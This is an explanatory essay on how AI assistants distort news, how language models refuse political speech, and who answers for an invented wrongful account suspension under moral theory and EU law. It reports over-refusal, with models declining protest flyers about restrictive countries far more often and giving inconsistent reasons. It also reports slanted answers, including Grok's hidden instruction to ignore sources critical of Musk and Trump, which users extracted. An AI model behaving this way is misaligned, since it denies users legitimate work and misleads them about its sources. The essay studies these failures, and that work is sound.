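Suppose a reader asks an AI assistant whether a mayor misused public money. A newspaper reported an opponent's allegation in March. In May it reported that auditors had cleared the mayor but criticised her record-keeping, and its editors put the clearance in the headline. The March article repeats the words of the question more often, so the assistant's search may rank it higher. If the assistant uses three passages from March and only the record-keeping passage from May, it may answer that the mayor faced allegations of misusing money and that auditors criticised her records. Both statements are true and both links work, but the answer leaves out that the auditors cleared her,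 which the editors considered the most important news.

Publishers can keep control of retrieval by running the chatbot themselves. ChatEurope (2026), a joint project of European media organisations, describes a chatbot that draws only on a database of its partners' articles. It received almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. When a question was vague, the chatbot was more likely to use articles from a period the reader didn't have in mind. The team first used the fastest language model available, but its answers left out details, so they switched to a slower one. This technical decision changed how much of each article reached the reader.

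Most assistants search the open web, where they can make serious mistakes in choosing sources. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, gives an example. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were serious reporting and added words to the quotation. It linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of this information, so readers could not tell from the answer that the segment was satire.

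Assistants also differ in what they refuse. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, asked several of them for news from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, such as RT and Sputnik. According to Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată*, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude supplied summaries, quotations and links. Gemini refused several requests but accepted some, while Meta AI refused consistently and cited the European restrictions. Some systems found pages that mentioned the sanctions but kept searching, and their final answers didn't always include a warning. RSF asked for these outlets explicitly, so its test can't show how often they appear in ordinary answers. OpenAI said it was examining the findings, and Anthropic said it was evaluating its web search function.

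### Headlines and notifications

A headline or phone notification is so short that one wrong inference can change its whole meaning. In December 2024, Apple's notification software condensed several BBC alerts into one line, which appeared under the BBC's name. It began with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself, which the BBC had never reported.

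The BBC's editors had approved each alert but never saw the combined version, because Apple's software wrote it on the reader's phone. After the BBC complained, Apple first promised clearer labels, then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. It later brought them back as an option, with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning. Readers who take the warning seriously still have to open the story, so the summary doesn't save them that effort.

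Google has also tested AI-written headlines in Discover, the news feed in its mobile app. In December 2025 the technology site The Verge found that Discover had put the headline "Steam Machine price revealed" on an article warning readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to be priced like a console. Valve hadn't revealed a price. Google initially described the headlines as a small experiment.

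### How many people get news this way

The Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the past week. The figure was 7% a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford's account of a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. About one in six people under 35 had done so, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. But Press Gazette reports that use was not rising in Britain or the United States.

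Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* gives a higher British figure from the communications regulator Ofcom, which found that 21% of adults had used AI for news in the past month. The institute asked about the past week, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

Surveys about chatbots probably understate how many people read news that an LLM has rewritten, because search engine users may see a summary without asking for one. The EBU and BBC cite research suggesting that more than half of people have seen an AI-generated search response. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of those who use chatbots for news trust it, but only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. If that is right, they usually read only the assistant's version.

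### What the broadcasters found

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact, without knowing which assistant had produced them. A "significant" issue was one that could materially affect the answer, for example by misleading the reader.

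| Assistant and model | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot (default, version not stated) | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity (default, version not stated) | 30% | 15% |

Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Without Gemini, the figure would have been about 34%. Only 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy, though many people have taken 45% to be the share of false answers. An answer with all its facts correct could still count towards the 45% if its link led to the wrong page.

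The raters worked for organisations that are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism. Hiding the assistants' names kept the raters from favouring one assistant over another, but not from judging all of them harshly. No one rated the broadcasters' own articles on the same scale, so the study can't show how much worse the assistants were than a newsroom. On the other hand, the organisers chose the questions well in advance, which left out many fast-moving stories, the kind that assistants handle worst. Even so, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing.

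Many of the broadcasters normally try to block assistants from their websites. They lifted the blocks for the test and told the assistants to use their articles where possible, so the assistants tested had better access to public broadcasters' content than they often have.

The answers improved after an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Refusals also fell, from 3% in the BBC's earlier test to 0.5% in the larger one. In a companion toolkit, the EBU and BBC list refusing a legitimate news question as an error.

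The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published a repeat. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Developers have since replaced the models behind these assistants, so the 2025 error rates are a poor guide to what a user will get now.

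### Tests from 2026

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated figures as current, several described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

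Inconsistent answers make errors hard to correct. A newspaper can attach a correction to an article, and later readers will see both. If an assistant gives a wrong answer on Sunday and the right one on Monday, the people who asked on Sunday still have the wrong answer and no reason to ask again.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more encouraging. NPR, an American broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to write 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They let falsehoods pass unchallenged less often than traditional search results did, while the AI summaries on search pages did so more often. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting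 foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the test covered six chatbots and four search engines.

The broadcasters' results are compatible with NPR's, because a chatbot can reject a false premise and still get a detail or a link wrong. NPR's comparison with ordinary search is valuable because it measures assistants against what people would otherwise use. A similar comparison for everyday news questions would be more useful than another error rate for assistants alone.

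### Ten models and a protest flyer

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board asked ten models in March 2026 to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders in ten places. Five actively enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the places that enforce such laws and 14% of requests about the others.

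| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The other two models were Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini. The average hides a great deal, since three of the models in the table made almost no distinction between the two groups. (A separate table in the Board's report seems to attach some Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT figures to the wrong models, because it contradicts the text.)

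The Board used four targets for each place, such as a named leader and the government as a whole, and repeated each request five times per target. Its classifiers sorted the responses into refusals and compliance, and agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. A limerick without criticism counted as a refusal. After allowing for differences among models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The 95% interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, partly because the thousands of responses covered only ten places.

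The researchers used English and reached the models through a programming interface, with the cloud providers' extra safety filters off, so people using a chatbot app may get different results. Writing a flyer is also a different task from answering questions about the news, and the assistants in the broadcasters' test almost never refused to answer news questions. The Board's questions about opinions are closer to news questions. When it asked whether Chinese leaders and institutions were doing a good job, or deserved support or protest, DeepSeek V3.2 gave the favourable answer all 60 times.

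The Board couldn't determine why the models refused. They may have learned an association from their training data, where writing about the Thai king often mentions the law against insulting him. Developers may have trained them to avoid endangering people, because a flyer could put its author in prison in Bangkok, or companies may have responded to pressure from governments. The Board suspects that training data explains some of the weaker differences and later training the more consistent ones. It warns against trusting the reasons that models give. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, declined to write a flyer against the Saudi crown prince "or any other specific political leader", but wrote one against Donald Trump all five times.

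A deliberate company-wide policy seems unlikely at Google, where one model refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. Local law does not easily explain the results for Taiwan, which has robust protection for free speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The political sensitivity of the subject may matter as much as the law. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, sees a "clear implication" that the models somehow reflect repressive countries' speech restrictions. His conclusion goes a little further than the evidence.

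The Board worries about someone in Brisbane who wants to protest against events in China. But its flyer prompt didn't mention Australia and placed the protest in the country being criticised. A model trained to protect users could reasonably have treated the flyer as meant for Beijing. Repeating the test with a protest in Brisbane would help distinguish caution about the user's safety from reluctance to criticise the leader.

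*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the Board's results with a concern of the US Federal Trade Commission. In July, the Commission proposed a policy statement on companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert considers the Commission's premise speculative but the problem the Board found real. The pattern in the Board's results could arise without anyone intending it.

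### Behaviour rules as editorial policy

Developers state some of their intentions publicly. OpenAI's Model Spec sets an objective point of view as the default. Anthropic's constitution, which serves much the same purpose, calls for balanced information on contested questions and reticence about the model's own political opinions. Broadcasters' impartiality guidelines contain similar provisions. AI company staff write the final text of both documents, even where they have invited public input, and a business that builds a product on the model can change some of the defaults.

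A model acquires most of its habits in training, whereas an editor can look up a guideline while working on a story. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises its own draft answers against written principles and revises them. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that follows the principles better, and further training makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

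One of the broadcasters' questions was "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?". Under a rule requiring balance on contested questions, one answer might present his supporters' view alongside his critics'. Another might begin with how political scientists classify his government and then give the objections. Both arguably follow the rule, so the comparisons made in training would determine which approach the model usually takes, and whether it treats the question as contested at all.

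Outsiders can read the rules, compare versions and test the answers, but they can't usually see the training comparisons, and a company may add instructions that contradict its public position. In February 2025, Grok's hidden instructions included one to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The public learned of it only because users got Grok to reveal its instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, removed the line and blamed an employee who had added it without approval. That May, after another unauthorised change, xAI began to publish Grok's instructions.

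Companies also test their own models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on a test of even-handedness, which compared answers to matched requests from opposite sides of American politics. The Board tested the same two models four months later and found the large gap between countries. The results are compatible, because a test of balance between Democrats and Republicans doesn't measure whether a model treats the British and Thai kings differently. The Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a legal restriction or company policy has shaped an answer.

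### Publishers' complaints and developers' replies

Publishers object to errors and to losing their relationship with readers. Luis Jiménez of the EBU told the Geneva meeting reported by Advanced Television that AI companies were making bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences". In BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. A newspaper can therefore lose readers' trust over a sentence its editors never saw, whoever turns out to be legally liable.

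The EBU and BBC want to control whether assistants use their journalism. They also want prominent links and an agreed format for attribution. Blocking an assistant gives a publisher some control, but the assistant may then answer from weaker sources. Small publishers have as little bargaining power here as they do when they buy AI tools.

Developers mostly reply that they are improving their products and sending readers to publishers. In response to the BBC's first study, OpenAI said it supported publishers by helping ChatGPT's users find good journalism through summaries, quotations, clear links and attribution. Perplexity has advertised 93.9% accuracy for one of its research modes. That score comes from short factual questions with fixed answers, so it is weak evidence of how well the mode handles a developing story or chooses sources.

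Publishers and Google also disagree about traffic. The EBU and BBC say the Financial Times has reported a 25% to 30% fall in readers arriving from search. Google said in August 2025 that total clicks from its search engine to websites had stayed relatively stable over the previous year. Both claims could be true if news sites lost readers while other sites, such as forums, gained them. Google could settle much of the dispute by publishing separate figures for news sites, including how often people click when a summary appears.

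## Who is responsible for a joint decision

An AI summary that misquotes a newspaper is the work of at least two organisations, and even more people may contribute to a moderation decision. When such a decision is wrong, each of them can usually blame someone else. Philosophers and social scientists have argued for decades about who should answer for such mistakes, mostly with examples from war, aviation and government. An invented case helps apply their arguments to online content.

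### A journalist loses her account

A journalist who covers extremist groups posts screenshots of one group's recruitment messages and explains how they work. An LLM that the platform rents from a vendor gives her account a score of 0.86 for promoting extremism, and the platform suspends it at once. An hour later, a reviewer looks at one screenshot and the model's score and confirms the suspension. He spends twenty seconds on the case because his target is 180 cases an hour. The journalist gets her account back after nine days, but by then she has lost a commission.

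Three weeks earlier, a manager had lowered the threshold for suspension from 0.90 to 0.80. A test had shown that the model would then wrongly suspend 230 accounts a week instead of 50. She accepted this because she expected the reviewers to reverse nearly all the mistakes. But they reverse about one in five, so the change raised the number of wrongful suspensions that survive review from 40 a week to 184. Nobody at the company has measured this. One of its engineers had read in the vendor's documentation that the model often mistakes quoting for endorsing. He didn't tell the manager because he assumed the reviewers would catch such cases.

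Saying that someone is "responsible" for the suspension could mean any of four things.

| | What it takes | Who fits in this case |
|---|---|---|
| **Causing it** | The suspension would not have happened without the person's act or omission | The manager, the reviewer, the vendor and perhaps the engineer |
| **Controlling it** | Knowing enough about what is happening, and being able to choose otherwise | The manager in part, the reviewer barely |
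| **Explaining it** | Being someone from whom others may demand reasons | The company, though none of its staff knows the whole story |
| **Repairing it** | Restoring the account, making up for the loss and preventing a repeat | The company |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, especially with who must legally pay for a harm. Blame for an outcome normally requires having both caused and controlled it, but the duties to explain and repair it don't. For example, a manager who joined a company yesterday might have to explain an account suspension and put it right, although she had nothing to do with it.

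### Machines that nobody controls

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that responsibility for ordinary machines follows control. The manufacturer describes in the manual how the machine will behave, and a user who operates it as described takes over control and responsibility. If a man burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

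Matthias argues that the usual ways of assigning responsibility fail for machines that learn. He imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting and causing a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the elevator would learn in that building, and could not have prevented the delay. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the elevator to be justly held responsible. He calls such cases the responsibility gap, and he doesn't expect society to close it by giving up the machines.

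Matthias's argument only partly fits the journalist's case. Most LLMs in use today don't learn while they work, so the platform can test the same version on thousands of posts before relying on it. A recommender that updates itself from each day's clicks is closer to the elevator. Matthias's point that nobody can read a neural network's knowledge directly from its internal numbers applies to the LLM too. He also counts supervision as impossible when it would cost too much, but a platform chooses how much to spend on supervision, and somebody at the company decided that twenty seconds was enough.

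### Did the manager accept the risk?

The usual reply to Matthias is that people who knowingly deploy an unpredictable machine are responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and can't blame the coin, because she knows the result is random. They also discuss Roorda's argument that autonomous weapons create no responsibility gap. If a commander follows proper targeting procedures, the weapon will operate only where it behaves as she intends, and if she deploys it anywhere else, she is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem.

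Matthias anticipated some of this in his footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling the elevators without proper warnings, and that a society may choose to use a risky technology because its benefits outweigh the risks. But he thinks statistics can't settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best doesn't rule out errors.

Much of the disagreement depends on that footnote. The manager could not have known that this journalist would lose her account, but she knew that the model would wrongly suspend about 230 people a week. Knowing that rate seems to be enough to make her responsible. If she had to foresee each mistake, hardly anyone who sets a policy for thousands of people would be responsible for its results, even if no machine were involved.

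A harder problem for the reply is that she accepted a smaller risk than the one she created. She thought only a few wrongful suspensions would survive review each week, but 184 did. To hold her responsible for the rest, we have to argue that she should have known better, not that she knowingly accepted the risk.

The journalist, who was the one harmed, had accepted nothing. If the lower threshold had been a sensible response to a wave of real recruitment posts, the manager might deserve no blame, but the company would still owe the journalist an explanation and her account. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. A platform could similarly cover the cost of its own mistakes instead of leaving it to the people it wrongly suspends. By 2023, Matthias was saying that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google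 and Apple (The Irish Times, 2023). That sounds more like a worry about power than about unpredictable machines.

### Many hands

Responsibility can also be lost when no machine is involved, because too many people take part in a decision. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. He argues that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone collectively, distorts responsibility, and he prefers to examine what each person did.

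In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that a person is responsible for an outcome if her act or omission helped to cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then examines the excuses that people in organisations often give.

The reviewer might say that any of his colleagues would also have confirmed the suspension. This is probably true, given how few mistakes they catch. Thompson rejects this excuse because every reviewer could use it, and then nobody would be responsible. But he also thinks that responsibility comes in degrees, depending on what alternatives a person realistically had. The reviewer could have read the text around the screenshot, but only by missing his target, so he bears a small share of the responsibility.

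The manager might say that she didn't know how little the reviewers caught. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Anyone who relies on reviewers deciding 180 cases an hour should expect them to miss a lot. The engineer has less of an excuse, because he knew about the model's weakness and assumed that someone else would deal with it.

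Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It is hard to identify who made the platform bad for journalists, but it should be possible to find out who was supposed to measure the reviewers' accuracy.

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit her argument for machine learning and list the other three as treating software errors as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. The platform could use all four in one letter to the journalist, saying that several teams worked on the system, all models make some errors, the system flagged her account automatically, and the vendor's contract excludes liability. She still wouldn't know whom to ask, even if all of this were true.

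Thompson admits that tracing responsibility to individuals has a limit, because the harm may be much greater than the faults even after everyone has been given their share of the blame. Here, a hasty click, an engineer's silence and a manager's optimism result in 184 wrongful suspensions every week.

Thompson proposes assigning responsibility in advance. An organisation should name particular people to watch for faults in how it works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they fail, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the harm. On the platform, one person's job might be to measure how many mistakes the reviewers catch and to raise the threshold if they catch too few. Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but he concedes that the two requirements conflict, because much of what overseers need to know will come from friends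 inside the organisation.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Assigning responsibility by role goes wrong when the role doesn't come with enough control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the person nearest the failure, takes the blame for it although she had little power to prevent it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

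One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot stopped working without those readings. The two pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. One of them pulled the nose up while the other pushed it down, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports nevertheless focused on the pilots' mistakes.

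American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish adds that regulators counted an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so when it did, only the pilot could be counted as having failed.

The reviewer is in a similar position. If the company blames the suspension on human error, the model keeps its good record and he may lose his job. This doesn't make him or the pilots blameless. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to save the plane, but objects that their mistakes hid everyone else's.

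She chose a few famous accidents and looked mainly at how the press and official reports described them, so her article shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians largely escaped blame. They couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public so slowly that investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer by then.

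Content reviewers are probably less exposed to public blame than pilots. When a reviewer suspends a journalist's account, newspapers will report that the platform did it and won't know the reviewer's name. The reviewer's employer is more likely to impose a penalty, by lowering their accuracy score or ending their contract. Not everyone blamed for an AI mistake is a crumple zone. The freelance writer whose summer reading list included invented novels, for example, could easily have checked the titles.

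AIhub extends the idea to systems that seem to be working, where people also do the corrective work that prevents most failures and the AI gets the credit for being reliable. In the invented case, reviewers reverse 46 wrongful suspensions a week, and the company could count all of them as successes of its AI enforcement.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to specify what control must involve for someone to be fairly held responsible. They start from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what this meant. Having a person in the loop isn't enough, because she may only be pressing a button whenever a light goes on.

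Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. They illustrate it with software that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it relied on snow in the background, which most of the wolf photographs had. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The platform's LLM seems to have a similar fault, since it reacts to recruitment messages even when someone posts them as a warning.

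Their other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. At the company, no single person has both kinds of understanding. The engineer knows the model's weakness but thinks dealing with it is the reviewers' job. The manager knows the threshold is her decision but overestimates the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost the same situation in an army, where programmers know a weapon's limits and commanders don't, and say there is arguably a responsibility gap.

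Matthias attributes the responsibility gap to the technology, but here it comes from how the company has organised its work. The company could close the gap without changing the model, for example by training the manager properly or requiring the engineer to tell her about known weaknesses. The same reasoning answers Roorda, because a rule that makes commanders responsible works only if they understand the weapon and feel that its actions are their own.

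The theory's authors accept that people can have meaningful human control over a system that makes bad decisions. A government could use an LLM to suspend every journalist who criticises it, and the official in charge could fully understand the system and know that people will hold him responsible. This would satisfy both conditions, because the system tracks his reasons, even though they are bad. Meaningful human control therefore shows only that someone can fairly answer for a platform's decisions, not that the decisions are good.

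### Can the whole system be responsible?

If no one person's fault is large enough to match the harm, perhaps the people and the machine are responsible together. *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines* defends a view of this kind. It treats people who produce a text with an algorithm as a single group. It judges the text as the group's work, as we already judge a committee's report, without dividing it into human and machine parts.

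The paper relies on the philosopher Stephanie Collins's account of when a group can have duties. The group needs a procedure for choosing its goals and assigning roles. Everyone with a role must also have some systematic influence on the group's decisions, a commitment to abide by them and enough information to do so. A team writing a company statement would meet these conditions. The people behind the suspension probably wouldn't, because the reviewer has no influence on the threshold and the vendor may not know what it is. The platform's own staff come closer, but the reviewer still lacks influence.

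It is also unclear what the machine adds to the group. An LLM can't commit itself, in the ordinary sense, to a group's decisions. The paper suggests that sceptics can count the algorithm as one of the group's resources instead of one of its members. But then the group consists of people and their equipment, and the machine bears none of the responsibility.

The standard objection is that responsibility shared by a whole system belongs to nobody. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome even though none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009) call this conclusion too quick in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. Thompson thinks we can fine an organisation whether or not it is a moral agent, but that real people will still bear the consequences and have to carry out the reforms. He objects only if individuals are not held responsible too.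 The American commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of names "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the political reasons, but thinks that leaving individuals out made the report a worse guide for future officials.

The journalist's case tests the objection. She needs someone to answer her letter, pay for her lost commission and change the threshold. The company can do all of this because it has an address, a bank account and managers. A "human-machine system" that includes the vendor, the reviewer and the model has none of these. Responsibility can therefore belong to a whole organisation, particularly the duties to explain and repair. But if "the system" means anything looser than an organisation, the objection seems right.

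### Where the verdicts differ

| View | Main verdict on the suspension | The reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody may have had enough control over the model's mistake | Responsible only if twenty seconds counts as a real check |
| Accepted risk | The manager is responsible for the errors she knowingly accepted | Hardly responsible |
| Thompson | The manager bears most of it, the engineer and reviewer some, and the company can also pay | Responsible for a small share |
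| Elish | Control was spread over many people, and blame may not follow it | Likely to get more blame than he deserves |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No individual meets the tracing condition, so there is a gap that the company could have prevented | In the loop but not in control |
| Whole system | The company is responsible for the result as a whole | Gets no separate verdict |

The views disagree most about the manager. She is excused if control requires predicting the particular mistake, but not if knowing the error rate is enough. On the accepted-risk view she answers only for the mistakes she expected, while on Thompson's view she also answers for those she should have expected. Thompson's view seems the most useful for platforms, because otherwise a manager could reduce her responsibility by never checking whether the reviewers catch anything.

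Some of these verdicts depend on details that an outsider would never see. If the account had scored 0.93, the platform would have suspended it under the old threshold too, so the manager's change would not have affected this journalist. The case against the manager would then have to be about the twenty-second reviews, if she was in charge of them. The tracing condition would still fail and the company would still answer for the result, because neither depends on whether the score was above 0.90.

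The vendor's share of responsibility depends on what the platform could have found out. The co-production paper cites Kirsten Martin's view that responsibility moves from a developer to a user when the user can see and correct the algorithm's errors. The vendor had documented the model's trouble with quotations and the platform could have tested for it, so most of the responsibility lies with the platform. If the vendor had replaced the model overnight without telling anyone, the manager's test results would have applied to a model no longer in use. More of the responsibility would then fall on the vendor, because it would have denied the platform the chance to check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

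## What the law requires of people and companies

EU law places the duties on the company, so they mostly don't depend on whether the manager was to blame for the journalist's suspension. If the journalist lives in the EU, the company must tell her why it suspended her account and consider her complaint, even if nobody at the company was at fault.

She has these rights under the DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022). A company's duties under the act depend on its size and what it does. Any company that stores content for its users must explain the restrictions it imposes on them. Online platforms, which also show that content to the public, must handle complaints and describe their recommender systems, unless they are small businesses. The heaviest duties fall on "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.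 The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each of them individually.

### Who must explain a decision

Article 14 requires a company to describe its restrictions in its terms and conditions, including how it uses algorithms and human review to enforce them. Article 17 requires the company to send a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content, or suspends their account or payments.

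The platform's statement to the journalist would have to name the rule, explain why her posts broke it, give the facts the platform relied on and tell her how to challenge the decision. It would also have to disclose that software had detected the posts and helped to decide the case. Article 17 does not expressly require the platform to reveal the score of 0.86, the threshold of 0.80 or the twenty seconds the reviewer spent, so she would not learn how little the human check added.

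Article 17 covers restrictions that a company imposes because it thinks content is illegal or breaks its terms. In the invented case of the war photograph, few followers saw it because the ranking system predicted few clicks. Since the company wasn't penalizing her for breaking a rule, the photographer would probably have no right to a statement about it, though the effect on her was much the same as a demotion.

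A platform that hides a user for a suspected violation must tell them why. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had breached Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in a case brought by Danny Mekić, a doctoral researcher. X had made his account harder to find after he posted about an EU proposal on child sexual abuse material, and had not properly told him why.

For ordinary ranking, people have to rely on Article 27. A platform must set out the main parameters of its recommender system in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It could write that it ranks posts mainly by how likely a person is to reply, share or like, because replies show the most interest. That might well satisfy Article 27, but readers couldn't learn from it that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. X has published its weights, which Article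 27 doesn't clearly require.

Under Article 15, companies must also publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The article doesn't define an error. Companies could seemingly give the rate as a percentage of all posts or of removals, and as Meta's figures showed, the two can differ enormously.

### Who must review it

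Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about a platform's decision. People whose reports about a post were rejected can complain too. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely solely on automated means.

This rule does not apply to the first decision. The wording is fairly clear, since Article 20(6) refers only to the decisions that a platform sends to complainants. Other parts of the DSA also provide for automated first decisions. Article 17 requires companies to disclose automation in the first decision, and Article 16 requires them to disclose it when they process a report of illegal content, but neither article bans it.

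The practical reason is the number of removals. On the invented platform with a million posts a day, software removed 12,000. Checking each removal for 30 seconds would take 100 hours a day. If one user in twenty complained, checking only the complaints would take five hours. But this catches mistakes only if the wronged users complain, and many won't bother or won't want to risk drawing attention to themselves, so their posts will stay down without any person having looked at them.

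It is also unclear how much Article 20(6) requires a person to do. "Supervision" could mean that a qualified employee decides each complaint, or that she oversees software that drafts the decisions and she reviews only some of them. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the ban on relying solely on automation, at least for the complaints she never sees. On either reading, the article sets no minimum review time and doesn't require her to judge the case before seeing the software's recommendation. The reviewer with a target of 180 cases an hour might formally satisfy the article if he knew the rules and the language. A platform must also handle complaints diligently, and that duty is probably the better argument against such a target.

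A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent settlement body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user pays little or nothing. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but the user can still go to court.

Data protection law sometimes applies to the first decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a separate case that Mekić brought, the Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to X's hidden restriction of his account. Suspending a journalist's account could plausibly have such an effect, but deleting one joke probably wouldn't.

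### Who must offer a choice

Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict her interests. A feed that shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order would normally qualify. If X's Following feed now ranks those posts by how each reader is likely to respond to them, it probably doesn't qualify, and X would need to offer another version without profiling.

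Article 27 adds that people must be able to select their preferred option directly from the place where the platform ranks the content. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because the unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram were hard to find and the apps kept switching people back to the profiled ones. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and keep the option people selected, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

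Platforms may still make the profiled feed the default, and most people don't change defaults. Users can opt out of the profiled feed, but Article 38 gives them no influence over its goals or how much a reply counts in its ranking.

### Who must assess and audit risk

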